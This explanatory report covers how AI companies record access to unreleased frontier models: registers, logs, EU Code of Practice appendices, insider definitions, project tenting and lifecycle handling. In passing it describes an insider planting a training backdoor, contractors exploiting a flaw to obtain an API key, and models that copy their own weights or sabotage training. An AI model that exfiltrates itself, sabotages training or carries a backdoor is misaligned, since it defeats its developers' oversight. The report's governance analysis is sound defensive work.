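# Recording who can access unreleased frontier AI models: registers, logs, reporting duties and employees' rights

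## Who can use a model before release, and why companies record it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and its first users are employees of the company that built it. For weeks or months before its release, they use it to write code and run experiments, and they test it for dangerous abilities. An *unreleased model* is a model, or a version of one, that its developer has not made available to the public. *Internal deployment* is the developer's use of such a model for its own work. Some unreleased models also have users outside the company, such as government testers or a few chosen customers, and some are never released to the public.

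A company has reason to know who can use an unreleased model and what they do with it, because the model can be more capable than anything on the market and may lack the safeguards of a public version. Outsiders mostly have to guess how many people have access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) set out the possibilities in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A company might open a new model to all staff (and to contractors, if their contracts allow it), to selected teams, or only to a handful of people such as the chief executive and the board.

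Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report published in April 2026, describes "widespread internal use" of an early version of the model. Anthropic's account of the release decision does not include the number of internal users. Outside testers, including government organisations, and a small number of partners working on cyber defence also had access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026) reports that four outside assessors will work with OpenAI's internal models and systems, and that at least one of them will see models that the public cannot yet use.

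### What each kind of access allows

The most common kind of access is prompting, which engineers also call inference access. A person sends the model a request and gets a reply. What a person can do by prompting depends on what the model can reach. OpenAI staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's statement of its safety practices, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, the site reports. A prompt to a model with these connections can lead to changes in the company's own software.

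Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that some internal users can also edit the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. Such an employee could tell the model to favour the employee's own interests. Stix and colleagues mention a loosely related episode at Elon Musk's company xAI, whose model Grok 3 was reportedly instructed for a time to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm the report.

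Developers normally train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A *helpful-only version* follows instructions without the usual refusals, so someone who wants its help with a crime doesn't have to trick it into cooperating. Testers need such a version because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, to assess dangerous capabilities. One of those assessments tested how much the model helped people with virology protocols, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only versions for research and development too.

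Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples that the user picks. It can teach the model a company's code, but it can also remove refusals, so a person with permission to fine-tune may be able to produce something close to a helpful-only version without asking for one. Each round of fine-tuning also creates a new variant. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations appear to let staff make these variants freely, and that the results are hard to track. Other staff may use a variant without checking what is in it. An access list entry for the parent model doesn't show who can use its variants.

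Another kind of access is to the *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Closing an account ends the other kinds of access, but it doesn't stop someone from using a copy that has already been made. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had introduced stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved states of a model, including its weights) to protect its internal work on Astra and similar models. Some people might have access to the weights without the other permissions, such as an engineer who maintains the storage system but has no account to chat with the model.

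### How long internal use lasts

The dates of Mythos Preview's first internal use and announcement are known unusually exactly. Early signs of the model's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to gain assurance that the model would not do damage when it interacted with the company's infrastructure. Staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks later. Even then the model remained unreleased, and only the chosen partners got access. The Mythos line has since moved on to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

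In older cases, companies had models for longer before the public saw them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch in 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022, which Stix and colleagues put at more than a year before the model's public appearance in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, but the only source for this is what that employee told a journalist.

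These figures are thin evidence of a shortening trend. Delaney and colleagues see one, comparing GPT-4's six months with three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5 in 2025, but the two periods are not comparable. According to their footnote, the three weeks are how long OpenAI gave access to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI's staff may have had GPT-5 for much longer.

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a "research" version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. People inside the companies were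 clearly using these models by the autumn, but without a start date, nobody outside can say how long they had been doing so.

### Misuse, theft and sabotage

An *insider* is an employee or contractor who has authorised access to a company's systems and could misuse that access. Delaney and colleagues sort the harm an insider could do with an unreleased model into misuse, theft of the weights, and sabotage of the company's AI research.

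Misuse is harm that someone does with the model's help. The gravest cases involve biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The extra danger depends on how much more capable the internal model is than public ones, since an employee gains little from an internal model that is no better than a public one. The gap was wide for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic found could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

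Theft of the weights takes the model out of its developer's control altogether. The thief, or anyone who buys the copy, can train away the remaining safeguards and use the model for any purpose. Outside hackers want weights too, but Delaney and colleagues think an internally deployed model is probably no easier for them to steal than a public one. In their view, internal deployment adds the risk of theft by trusted insiders.

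Sabotage is a less familiar risk. Companies use their current models, data and tests to build the next model, so a person who tampers with any of these can affect future models. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who subtly alters training data or evaluation measures to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that passes from one generation to the next, until a whole line of models serves that employee. The example is hypothetical, and insider threats are outside the main scope of their study. If such sabotage did happen, the damage might surface long after the tampering, and investigators would need records of who had access at the time.

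Records deter misuse when employees expect the company to trace their requests and copied files, but records will not stop everyone. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said its protections at the time could not defend against sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues also trace the same harms to models that act without human instigation, and Mills attributes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. In such cases, a record of human access can help an investigator establish who started the model and with what permissions, but it does not fully explain what happened.

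### The register and the log

Companies can keep two kinds of record of access to an unreleased model. An *access register* lists the people allowed to use the model, with the kind of access, the reason and the dates. An *access log* records each use of the model, with the account, the time and the purpose.

In an invented example, a company's register records that a biologist may prompt the helpful-only version of a model from 2 to 27 March, to test it on virology questions. The log shows 140 requests to that version from the biologist's account on the night of 9 April. Together, the two records show that somebody used the account thirteen days after the permission expired. A company with only the log could mistake the requests for permitted testing, because the log doesn't record when the testing was supposed to end. With only the register, it wouldn't know that the account still worked.

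Even a register and a log together may not show who used a model, because the log identifies an account that someone else may have been using. If someone steals the weights, the log can record the copying but not what the thief does next, because that happens on machines the company cannot monitor.

There is better public evidence about logs than about registers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. Some prompting without tools may therefore go unmonitored. OpenAI may well also check each use against a list of approved people, but this statement doesn't show that, because it concerns only what models and their users do.

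### Rules written for release

Much AI regulation imposes its duties when a product reaches customers. Kwon and Casper trace this approach to ordinary product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the risk comes from use outside the company. Neither assumption holds for internal deployment. Their examples include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two frontier AI laws that define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and tie their public transparency reports to that event. Other provisions in both laws require large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban non-compliant deployment, but the ban would not affect a system that never left its developer's custody.

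Assessments can also go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools through February. By March the model could have substantially different abilities, even though no single change was large enough, by the company's own criteria, to require a new disclosure. A manager's approval from January would be out of date for the same reason. Regulators would find it hard to notice these changes. They can learn about a public model from users, researchers and the press, but they don't have these sources for an internal model, and they can't demand documents about a model unless they know it exists.

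The law does reach models used inside a company, though through terms that remain vague or untested. In April 2025, before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Yet their own review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. Kwon and Casper likewise think the EU's AI Act could plausibly cover internal deployment, because it counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service.

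Several other areas of law affect these records. Export control law can treat a foreign employee's access to controlled technology as an export to that employee's country. Privacy law restricts what a company may collect and keep about named people, and labour law in some countries gives an elected works council a say before monitoring starts. Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which a company may refuse someone access, and whistleblower law protects employees who report dangers. Most rules on model security do not require a register of named people. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe its security measures and follow that description, but Delaney and colleagues observe that these laws set no minimum standard for the measures. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to protect against insider threats. Companies largely decide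 for themselves whether to keep a list of names for security purposes.

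## What an access register contains

No frontier AI company appears to have published the format of its access register, so this section draws the likely contents from documents written for other purposes. The most detailed is the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues recommend what a company should tell regulators about access, and Anthropic has published some plans for controlling access. None of these documents lists a register's fields, so each field below is either based on an explicit rule or recommendation or inferred from one.

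### The fields of an entry

The biologist in the earlier example had permission to prompt a helpful-only model from 2 to 27 March. Suppose that she works for an outside laboratory. Her entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Ana Ferreira, personal account 4471 |
| Employer | Outside laboratory, under contract |
| Model and version | Model K, helpful-only version of 20 February |
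| Access tier | Prompting only |
| Reason | Virology tests before release |
| Approvers | Head of biological testing; a member of the security team |
| Start and end | 2 March to 27 March |
| Vetting | Background check completed 11 January |
| Duties acknowledged | Rules of use and confidentiality terms, signed 1 March |

The name ties each account to one person. Appendix 4.1 of the Code restricts account sharing and calls for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a hardware key. If three testers share a login, no one can tell from the log which of them sent a request, even if the register lists all three. Under Appendix 4.3, a signatory explicitly authorises "only required software and persons" to reach a model's weights, so a program that reaches them on its own, such as an automated test or an AI agent, needs authorisation too. It would be sensible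 for the company to enter the name of an employee responsible for that program.

Delaney and colleagues ask for separate figures for employees and contractors, which a company can't produce unless it records who employs each person. Recording the employer also helps a company respond to a breach. In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a breach by a handful of contractors from firms that label data for it. They had used a security flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model. They then ran models, including Mythos Preview, for purposes other than their assigned tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A register alone wouldn't have stopped them, but if every entry names the employer, a company that catches one contractor can quickly find everyone else who works for the same firm.

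In a register entry, the version of a model matters as much as its name. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of that month, notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters, and Mythos 5 was open only to invited users. An entry that recorded an engineer's access as "the weights of Fable 5" would suggest access to a public product and hide that the engineer could also run Mythos 5. Signatories to the Code need to distinguish versions anyway, because their reports to the EU's AI Office describe the versions in use and how their safeguards and risks differ.

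Some internal variants exist only briefly. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on only the riskiest of several similar models, with a note explaining why its argument also applies to the others. This works for a report but not for a register, because an investigator may need to know who had access to a specific variant on a given day.

The access tier records what the person may do. Delaney and colleagues give prompting, fine-tuning and access to weights as examples, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Other kinds of access fall between these. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers may need a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it works), its gradients (which show how changes to the weights would affect its results) and its raw output scores. A tester with these sees much more than someone who only sends prompts, but can't necessarily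 copy the weights. Appendix 4.4 also covers people with access to the systems that control access to the weights. An administrator of such a system could give themselves access, so a register should have a tier for administrators, even those who never use the model.

The clearest text on recording the reason for access, the approver and the end date comes from a company, Anthropic. Its history page for the Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, still carries non-binding plans from October 2024 that include several clearance levels and a set of permissions for each role (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer who wanted access to the weights would have to give a justification, get an employee's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. The access would be temporary and would carry the fewest permissions that the task needed. Anthropic added that many of the listed security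 measures were already in place, but it did not identify them. The plans show what the company thought sensible in 2024, but its current process for approving access is not public.

A specific written reason, such as "virology tests before release", lets a later reviewer check whether the access is still needed, while "research" would fit almost anyone at an AI company. Recording the approver tells an investigator whom to ask why the access seemed necessary. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report whether sensitive operations need authorisation from more than one party. In the invented entry, a member of the security team signs alongside the head of testing, who wants the work done. An end date lets a computer withdraw the permission. The Code sets no maximum length for a permission, but its signatories recheck authorisations for access to model weights at least every six months.

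Vetting has firmer support. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, and on those who might reasonably obtain such access. A company therefore has to check likely candidates before it adds them to the list. The wording may not cover a tester who only prompts a helpful-only version, since prompting doesn't let anyone read the weights. Delaney and colleagues instead ask for a summary of the checks made before hiring for "high-risk roles", which could easily include such a tester. The register needs only the kind of check, its date and whether the person passed. The findings can stay in a personnel file that fewer people see. Privacy and employment law also limit what the company may investigate.

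The last field, a staff member's signature for the rules that come with a particular model, has the weakest basis, because neither the Code nor Delaney and colleagues call for it. Under the Code, signatories train people to recognise and report insider threats, and outside evaluators must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. Delaney and colleagues ask whether employees learn to recognise phishing and coercion, and whether an employee who is being targeted can report it confidentially. A company may still want the signature, because without it someone who passed a model's output to a friend could claim not to have known the rule.

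### Copies and people in the EU Code

Appendix 4.2 of the Code calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a model's weights. This sounds more like an access register than anything else in the Code, but it accounts for copies of the weights, and a company could keep it perfectly without knowing who can log in to the machines listed. The rest of the appendix covers protecting the copies. The company should receive an alert when someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage. It should encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them afterwards. Where appropriate, special hardware should also shield them while the model runs. The company should let only people who need to be in a data centre enter it, and inspectors should look for anyone else.

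Appendix 4.3 of the Code calls on signatories to recheck every six months who is authorised to have access. This would be hard to do without a list of those people, so companies need a register in practice, although the Code doesn't explicitly ask for one. The appendix also calls on signatories to limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface that is not "hardened". A hardened interface makes theft harder, for instance by capping how much data can leave in a given time. Engineers who work directly on a server, outside any such cap, would need to be a small group, but the Code doesn't specify a maximum number.

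It is less clear whether someone who only prompts a model has what the Code calls "interface-access" to its weights. The mention of output limits suggests that they do, because prompting services commonly have such limits. If they don't, this appendix doesn't require a company to individually authorise the people who prompt a helpful-only version, even though that version may be the most useful one to someone planning an attack.

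In the Code, "unreleased" describes a model's weights, so these measures still apply after a company starts selling access to the model. They end when anyone can download the weights or when the company securely deletes them. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. As open models improve, an older internal model can therefore become exempt while its developer still uses it.

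Signatories can phase the measures in as a model's capabilities grow. They can also replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, provided they justify the change in their report to the AI Office. For example, a company might account for its copies without the registry and still keep its commitment.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, because a developer may show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta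 declined to sign.

### Counts for a regulator

A regulator can learn from a register without seeing the names on it. Delaney and colleagues propose that a company report the criteria that decide who gets each kind of access, the approximate number of employees and contractors at each tier, and a separate number for people who can use versions with reduced safeguards. The proposal covers internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released to the public. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice, but justify them on safety grounds.

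A company can use access counts to help show that its internal use is acceptably safe. It can argue that its insiders lack the means, motive or opportunity to do serious harm, and the counts bear on opportunity. If only 20 people can read the weights, the company can watch each of them more closely than it could watch 500. The counts don't show whether it does, so the guide also asks how the company monitors access and whether it logs every interaction. It also asks for penetration tests in which testers pose as an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service.

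Delaney and colleagues would put all of this in a confidential annex for regulators, except the material on misbehaving models, which is more suitable for a public summary. They argue that an insider could use a description of access criteria, monitoring and vetting to evade them, and they compare such a description to penetration test results, which companies rarely publish. The number of people with access can be sensitive for a similar reason. If a company announced that two contractors could read its weights, a foreign intelligence service would know how few people it had to find. But a confidential annex would leave the public, and most employees, guessing how many people have access.

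The figures in this example are for an invented company with 1,500 employees and 400 contractors. It uses a standard version and a helpful-only version of Model K internally.

| Access to Model K | Who qualifies | Employees | Contractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, standard version | Technical and product staff; contractors on named projects | 1,200 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Fine-tuning | Research and training teams | 90 | 10 | 100 |
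| Reading the weights | Storage and training engineers, with a second approval | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Prompting, helpful-only version | Biology and cyber testers, for a fixed period | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The last column adds up to 1,524, but only 1,354 people out of 1,900 have access, because many are counted in more than one tier. Everyone who can fine-tune the model or prompt the helpful-only version can also prompt the standard one, and so can 20 of the 24 people who can read the weights. The other four are storage engineers without an account to chat with the model. A regulator comparing this company with another would need to know whether each company counted people once overall or once per tier.

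The separate figure for the helpful-only version could also understate how many people can get a model that rarely refuses. The company would report 50 people with access to that version, but the 100 people with permission to fine-tune might be able to make their own equivalent. If ten people belong to both groups, 140 people could get such a model. Under the guide, the company would report the size of each group but not the overlap, which it could find in its own register.

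### Who counts as an insider

Delaney and colleagues count employees and contractors who work with a foreign government or a criminal group as insiders. The Code defines insider threats more broadly, also including a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages training. A list of authorised people would do little to prevent either. Signatories guard against these threats by running models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) and checking training data for tampering.

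Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, classified human insiders by their access to model weights. Sophisticated insiders were those who had persistent access, or could request time-limited access, to systems that process the weights, and all others were basic insiders. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders under ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, but treated sophisticated and state-compromised insiders as out of scope. When it made this change, Anthropic noted that the earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

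"Sophisticated" in this definition describes a person's permissions, regardless of skill. Suppose the invented company adopted the definition and let another 180 engineers request temporary access to the machines that process weights. Those engineers and the 24 people who already have access would make 204 sophisticated insiders, and the company could meet its standard without being able to stop any of them. The rule on who may ask for access would matter more than the list of who has it. The remaining 1,696 people would be basic insiders, including any tester who could prompt the helpful-only version but had no route to its weights. This classification makes some sense in a standard about theft of weights, but it is a poor guide to who could misuse the model.

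The definition also led to a dispute about the companies that run the data centres. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "insiders" means employees of Anthropic, or at most its contractors. On that reading, the amendment of May 2025 could not have excluded employees and executives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic still had to protect its weights against them. On the opposite, literal reading, a technician with persistent access to a machine that processes weights has the access the definition describes, regardless of employer.

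The policy's text partly supports the critic. Anthropic placed the definition in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and it dealt with models on a partner's machines in a separate requirement. But the definition mentions only access and has no condition about the employer, so the text doesn't settle the matter. If 300 of a cloud provider's technicians can reach the servers that the invented company rents, the literal reading raises the number of sophisticated insiders from 204 to 504. None of the 300 would be in the company's register unless it asked the provider for their names.

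Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has long sections on regular risk reports and puts its notes on the security levels in an appendix. The exclusion did not end immediately with the old text. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that it could not stop sophisticated insiders because, in a passage Delaney and colleagues quote, such a defence needs more investment in security than the company had yet achieved. Version 2.2 had given a more reassuring reason for leaving out state programmes that recruit insiders: further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to their ability to do harm.

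The data-labelling contractors who used Mythos Preview took no weights, according to The Next Web, so under the old split they would have been basic insiders, the group with less access, if they were insiders at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that offline monitoring, a review of use after the event, still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters, so work on even this easier part of the insider problem was incomplete.

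### Narrowing the list by project

A company can shorten its list by giving people access only to the projects they work on. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* described such a system at OpenAI, called "information tenting". Its main rule was that employees needed specific clearance for each project they accessed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

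The rule also covered conversations. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared office space. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI was reducing how many employees could access sensitive information and the rooms where they could talk about it. All four accounts draw on the same newspaper story, so they don't confirm one another.

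According to press reports, OpenAI's aim was to keep secrets from competitors, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. This kind of clearance protects knowledge about a project, such as its algorithms and plans. It overlaps with permission to use the model, but an employee might attend every Strawberry meeting without having an account on the model, and a tester might have an account but know nothing about how the model works. A company that uses tents would therefore need to record both who is cleared to know about a project and who is permitted to use the model.

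Other companies may draw the boundaries differently. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed dividing access by type of asset, partly to limit how far an attacker could get after breaking in at one point. It named training techniques among the sensitive assets. It also planned research tools that would let staff work on projects without direct access to the weights. Less has become public about such divisions since 2025. The checkpoint isolation and encryption that OpenAI announced with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 protect stored copies but do not determine how many people may use the model.

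Maginative reports that some staff found tenting's restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. OpenAI later refined the system, but its current form is not public.

Restricting access also hinders safety work. Suppose the invented company confines its next model to a project group of 200, including ten of its 80 safety researchers. The number of people who can prompt the newest model falls from 1,350 to 200, about 85 per cent, which reduces the opportunity for misuse. But the other 70 safety researchers can no longer try the model, and neither can an engineer in another department who might have noticed something strange and reported it.

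The Code guards against the extreme case, in which nobody independent of the project sees the model. Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams get adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which it suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same, subject to the background checks in Appendix 4.4. But a company could satisfy these provisions with a small team, and they don't give access to an internal critic who isn't on it. Measure 8.3 lists being able to openly challenge decisions about risk as one sign of a healthy culture, but it doesn't give the people who do so a right to use the model.

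Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, but showed them to its internal stress-testing team and to technical employees more broadly. It also planned to ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. As a partial remedy, a company with a closely held model could do the same with its test results, letting hundreds of employees read them while only a few could prompt the model. Those readers could find weak points in the reasoning, but they could not run a test that the evaluation team had left out.

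The counts that Delaney and colleagues propose would not reveal such a loss, because they sort people by access and employment but not by the work they do. A regulator who saw the count fall from 1,350 to 200 would know that the company had tightened access, but not whether the remaining 200 included ten safety researchers or none. The company could supply that number if the reason field in its register distinguished safety work from other reasons for access.

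## When the register is opened, updated and closed

A model's weights exist from the first day of training until someone deletes the last copy, and the group of people with a reason to use them changes several times in between. A company therefore has to decide when to start a list of those people, when to shorten it, and when it can stop keeping one. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 show the company tightening its controls at a particular moment, although they are about security in general more than lists of names. Securities law and biosecurity law have much more exact rules for such lists, and some of those rules would work for AI.

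### From the start of training to retirement

Sabotage is a better reason than misuse to open the register on the first day of training. A backdoor planted during training may not be discovered until much later, whereas an early checkpoint can barely write a sentence, so there is almost nothing to misuse. The list of people who can change the training data or code is short at this stage and takes little work to keep. It is hard to reconstruct later because people change teams and administrators delete old accounts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards "across all stages of the training process". That commits the company to safeguards from the start, but it doesn't set a date for starting a list of people.

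Nobody can predict exactly when training will produce a checkpoint worth prompting. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has signatories run quick evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they may define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. They must describe and justify these points in their safety framework. A company could use the same points for its register. For example, it might test a checkpoint each time the training compute doubles, and require an individual entry for prompting as soon as a checkpoint beats the company's best public model on a few tests. The threshold should be low, because quick tests miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and making an entry too early adds only a little paperwork.

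A test result that suggests a dangerous ability is the clearest reason to shorten the list. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which ties the company's precautions to what a model can do. OpenAI responded with isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

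OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure, which is sensible because a company that waits for a confirmed result leaves everyone on its register during the weeks when it knows least about the danger. But the controls that OpenAI described mostly restrict what people and models can reach, and a company could adopt all of them without removing anyone from its register. After a worrying result, specialists also need access to test the ability, often with a helpful-only version of the model. The company would therefore have to close many general entries and open a few short-term ones for testers at about the same time.

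OpenAI's threshold may also change. The company said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Internal deployment usually adds the most names to the register. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before staff began to use the model widely, and a company could finalise its register at the same kind of review. If it opens a model to all technical staff, recording only that rule would not show an investigator who had access on a given day, because people join and leave the technical staff every week. The company also needs to recheck the register when the model gains new tools, because people with permission to prompt it can then do more. The Code treats new tools and new uses as possible grounds for updating a company's report to the AI Office, and the company could recheck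 its register on the same occasions.

When an AI company previews a model to chosen partners, it has more people to record but no reason yet to close the register, because the model is still not public. European securities law makes a similar distinction. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in two rulings of March and April 2026 that disclosure to a limited circle does not count as publication.

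Once a model is released, the register no longer needs entries for ordinary prompting, because anyone can get the same access. It still needs entries for access to the weights, fine-tuning and helpful-only versions, and to any later checkpoint that staff are already using. It may also need to list outside users who can use functions withheld from most others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to withhold the model's strongest cyber functions from most users at release.

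Companies retire some models without ever releasing them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Deactivating a model stops people from prompting it, but a company may keep the weights, for instance as evidence. The company could then close the entries for people who could prompt the model on the day of deactivation, and close the entries for people with access to the weights only after it has deleted every copy. It would need to keep the closed register even longer, because someone may discover a theft or a backdoor after the model is gone.

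### Events that change an entry

Most changes to a register happen because somebody takes a new job, goes on leave or finishes a contract, not because of anything to do with the model. The table gives a suggested, workable way to handle each event, since companies do not appear to publish their own procedures in this detail.

| Event | Change to the register | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | New entry once the approver has agreed and the person has passed vetting and signed the rules | A colleague lends an account while the newcomer waits |
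| Change of role | End the old entry; open a new one only if the new job needs access | The old permission survives beside the new one |
| Leave | Pause the access; check the reason again on return | An unused account stays open and nobody watches it |
| End of contract | End the entry on the contract's last day; ask for fresh approval if the contract is renewed | The contract ends early and the register keeps the original date |
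| Suspension | Withdraw every kind of access at once; keep the entry and mark it suspended | Someone deletes the entry and destroys evidence |
| Departure | Withdraw access at the end of the last shift; cancel keys and reassign programs | A key that the person created still works |

A change of role is the easiest event to miss. The payroll department knows when someone leaves the company, and one message can close all of that person's accounts. But a biology tester who moves to a product team keeps her badge, laptop and login. Her new manager may not know that she can still prompt a helpful-only model, and her old manager has no particular reason to think about it.

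If a company suspects someone of copying weights, it should suspend their access before or when it tells them, because a few minutes' warning could be enough to start another copy. But it shouldn't treat the suspension as a finding of guilt. The register entry should show who ordered the suspension and when, so that the company can restore access if the suspicion proves wrong.

When an engineer leaves the company, an automated test or AI agent that she set up to use the model under her authority can keep running. If the register names her as the person responsible for the program, the company can find it and either stop it or assign it to someone else.

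In each case, someone has to change both the register and the computer system that enforces it. Otherwise an account can stay open after its entry has ended, as the biologist's did in the earlier example. A company can avoid this by having the system read the end date from the register, so that nobody has to remember to close the account.

### The European insider list

Inside information is precise, unpublished information that would probably move the price of a company's shares, such as news of a planned takeover. Because anyone who has it could trade before the public finds out, Article 18 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to keep an *insider list*. In the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024), the list covers everyone who works for the company and has access to inside information, including advisers and accountants. Firms that act on the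 company's behalf must keep their own lists. The official page for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) dates the latest consolidated version to 5 June 2026, and templates that the European Commission adopted a week later describe the same basic duty.

Each entry identifies the person, gives the reason for including them, and records the date and time they obtained access. The company must update the list promptly when someone gains or loses access, or when the reason for their access changes. Every update must give the date and time of the change, which may be earlier than when someone recorded it.

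Investigators need the time of each entry as well as the date. If an accountant bought shares at 10:15 and the list shows that she learned of a takeover at 11:40 that day, the recorded time supports her innocence. Exact times are also useful to an AI company, because a request logged at 10:15 from an account approved at 11:40 shows that something went wrong. The duty to record a new reason is just as useful. It would catch the biology tester who moved to a product team, where the reason in her entry was no longer true even though nothing had changed in the system that controlled her account.

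Companies must also take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that each person on the list acknowledges the legal duties in writing and knows the penalties for insider dealing and unlawful disclosure. Someone who refuses to sign stays on the list, because it records who has access, and an adviser can learn of a takeover by phone before receiving the form. An AI company can be stricter by withholding the account until the person signs. It might use the form to forbid sharing the account or copying outputs to a private device, and to require the person to report a lost security key.

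Asking someone to sign for a secret model tells them that the model exists. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in the 2026 rulings. According to Mondaq, the news that one is on an insider list is not in itself inside information, but it can become so when combined with other facts. An AI company could limit what the form reveals by using a codename and leaving out the model's abilities.

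The financial regulator doesn't approve the names in advance, but it can ask for the list at any time, and the company must provide it as soon as possible. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking the rules on insider lists at €1 million or more for a company and €500,000 or more for an individual.

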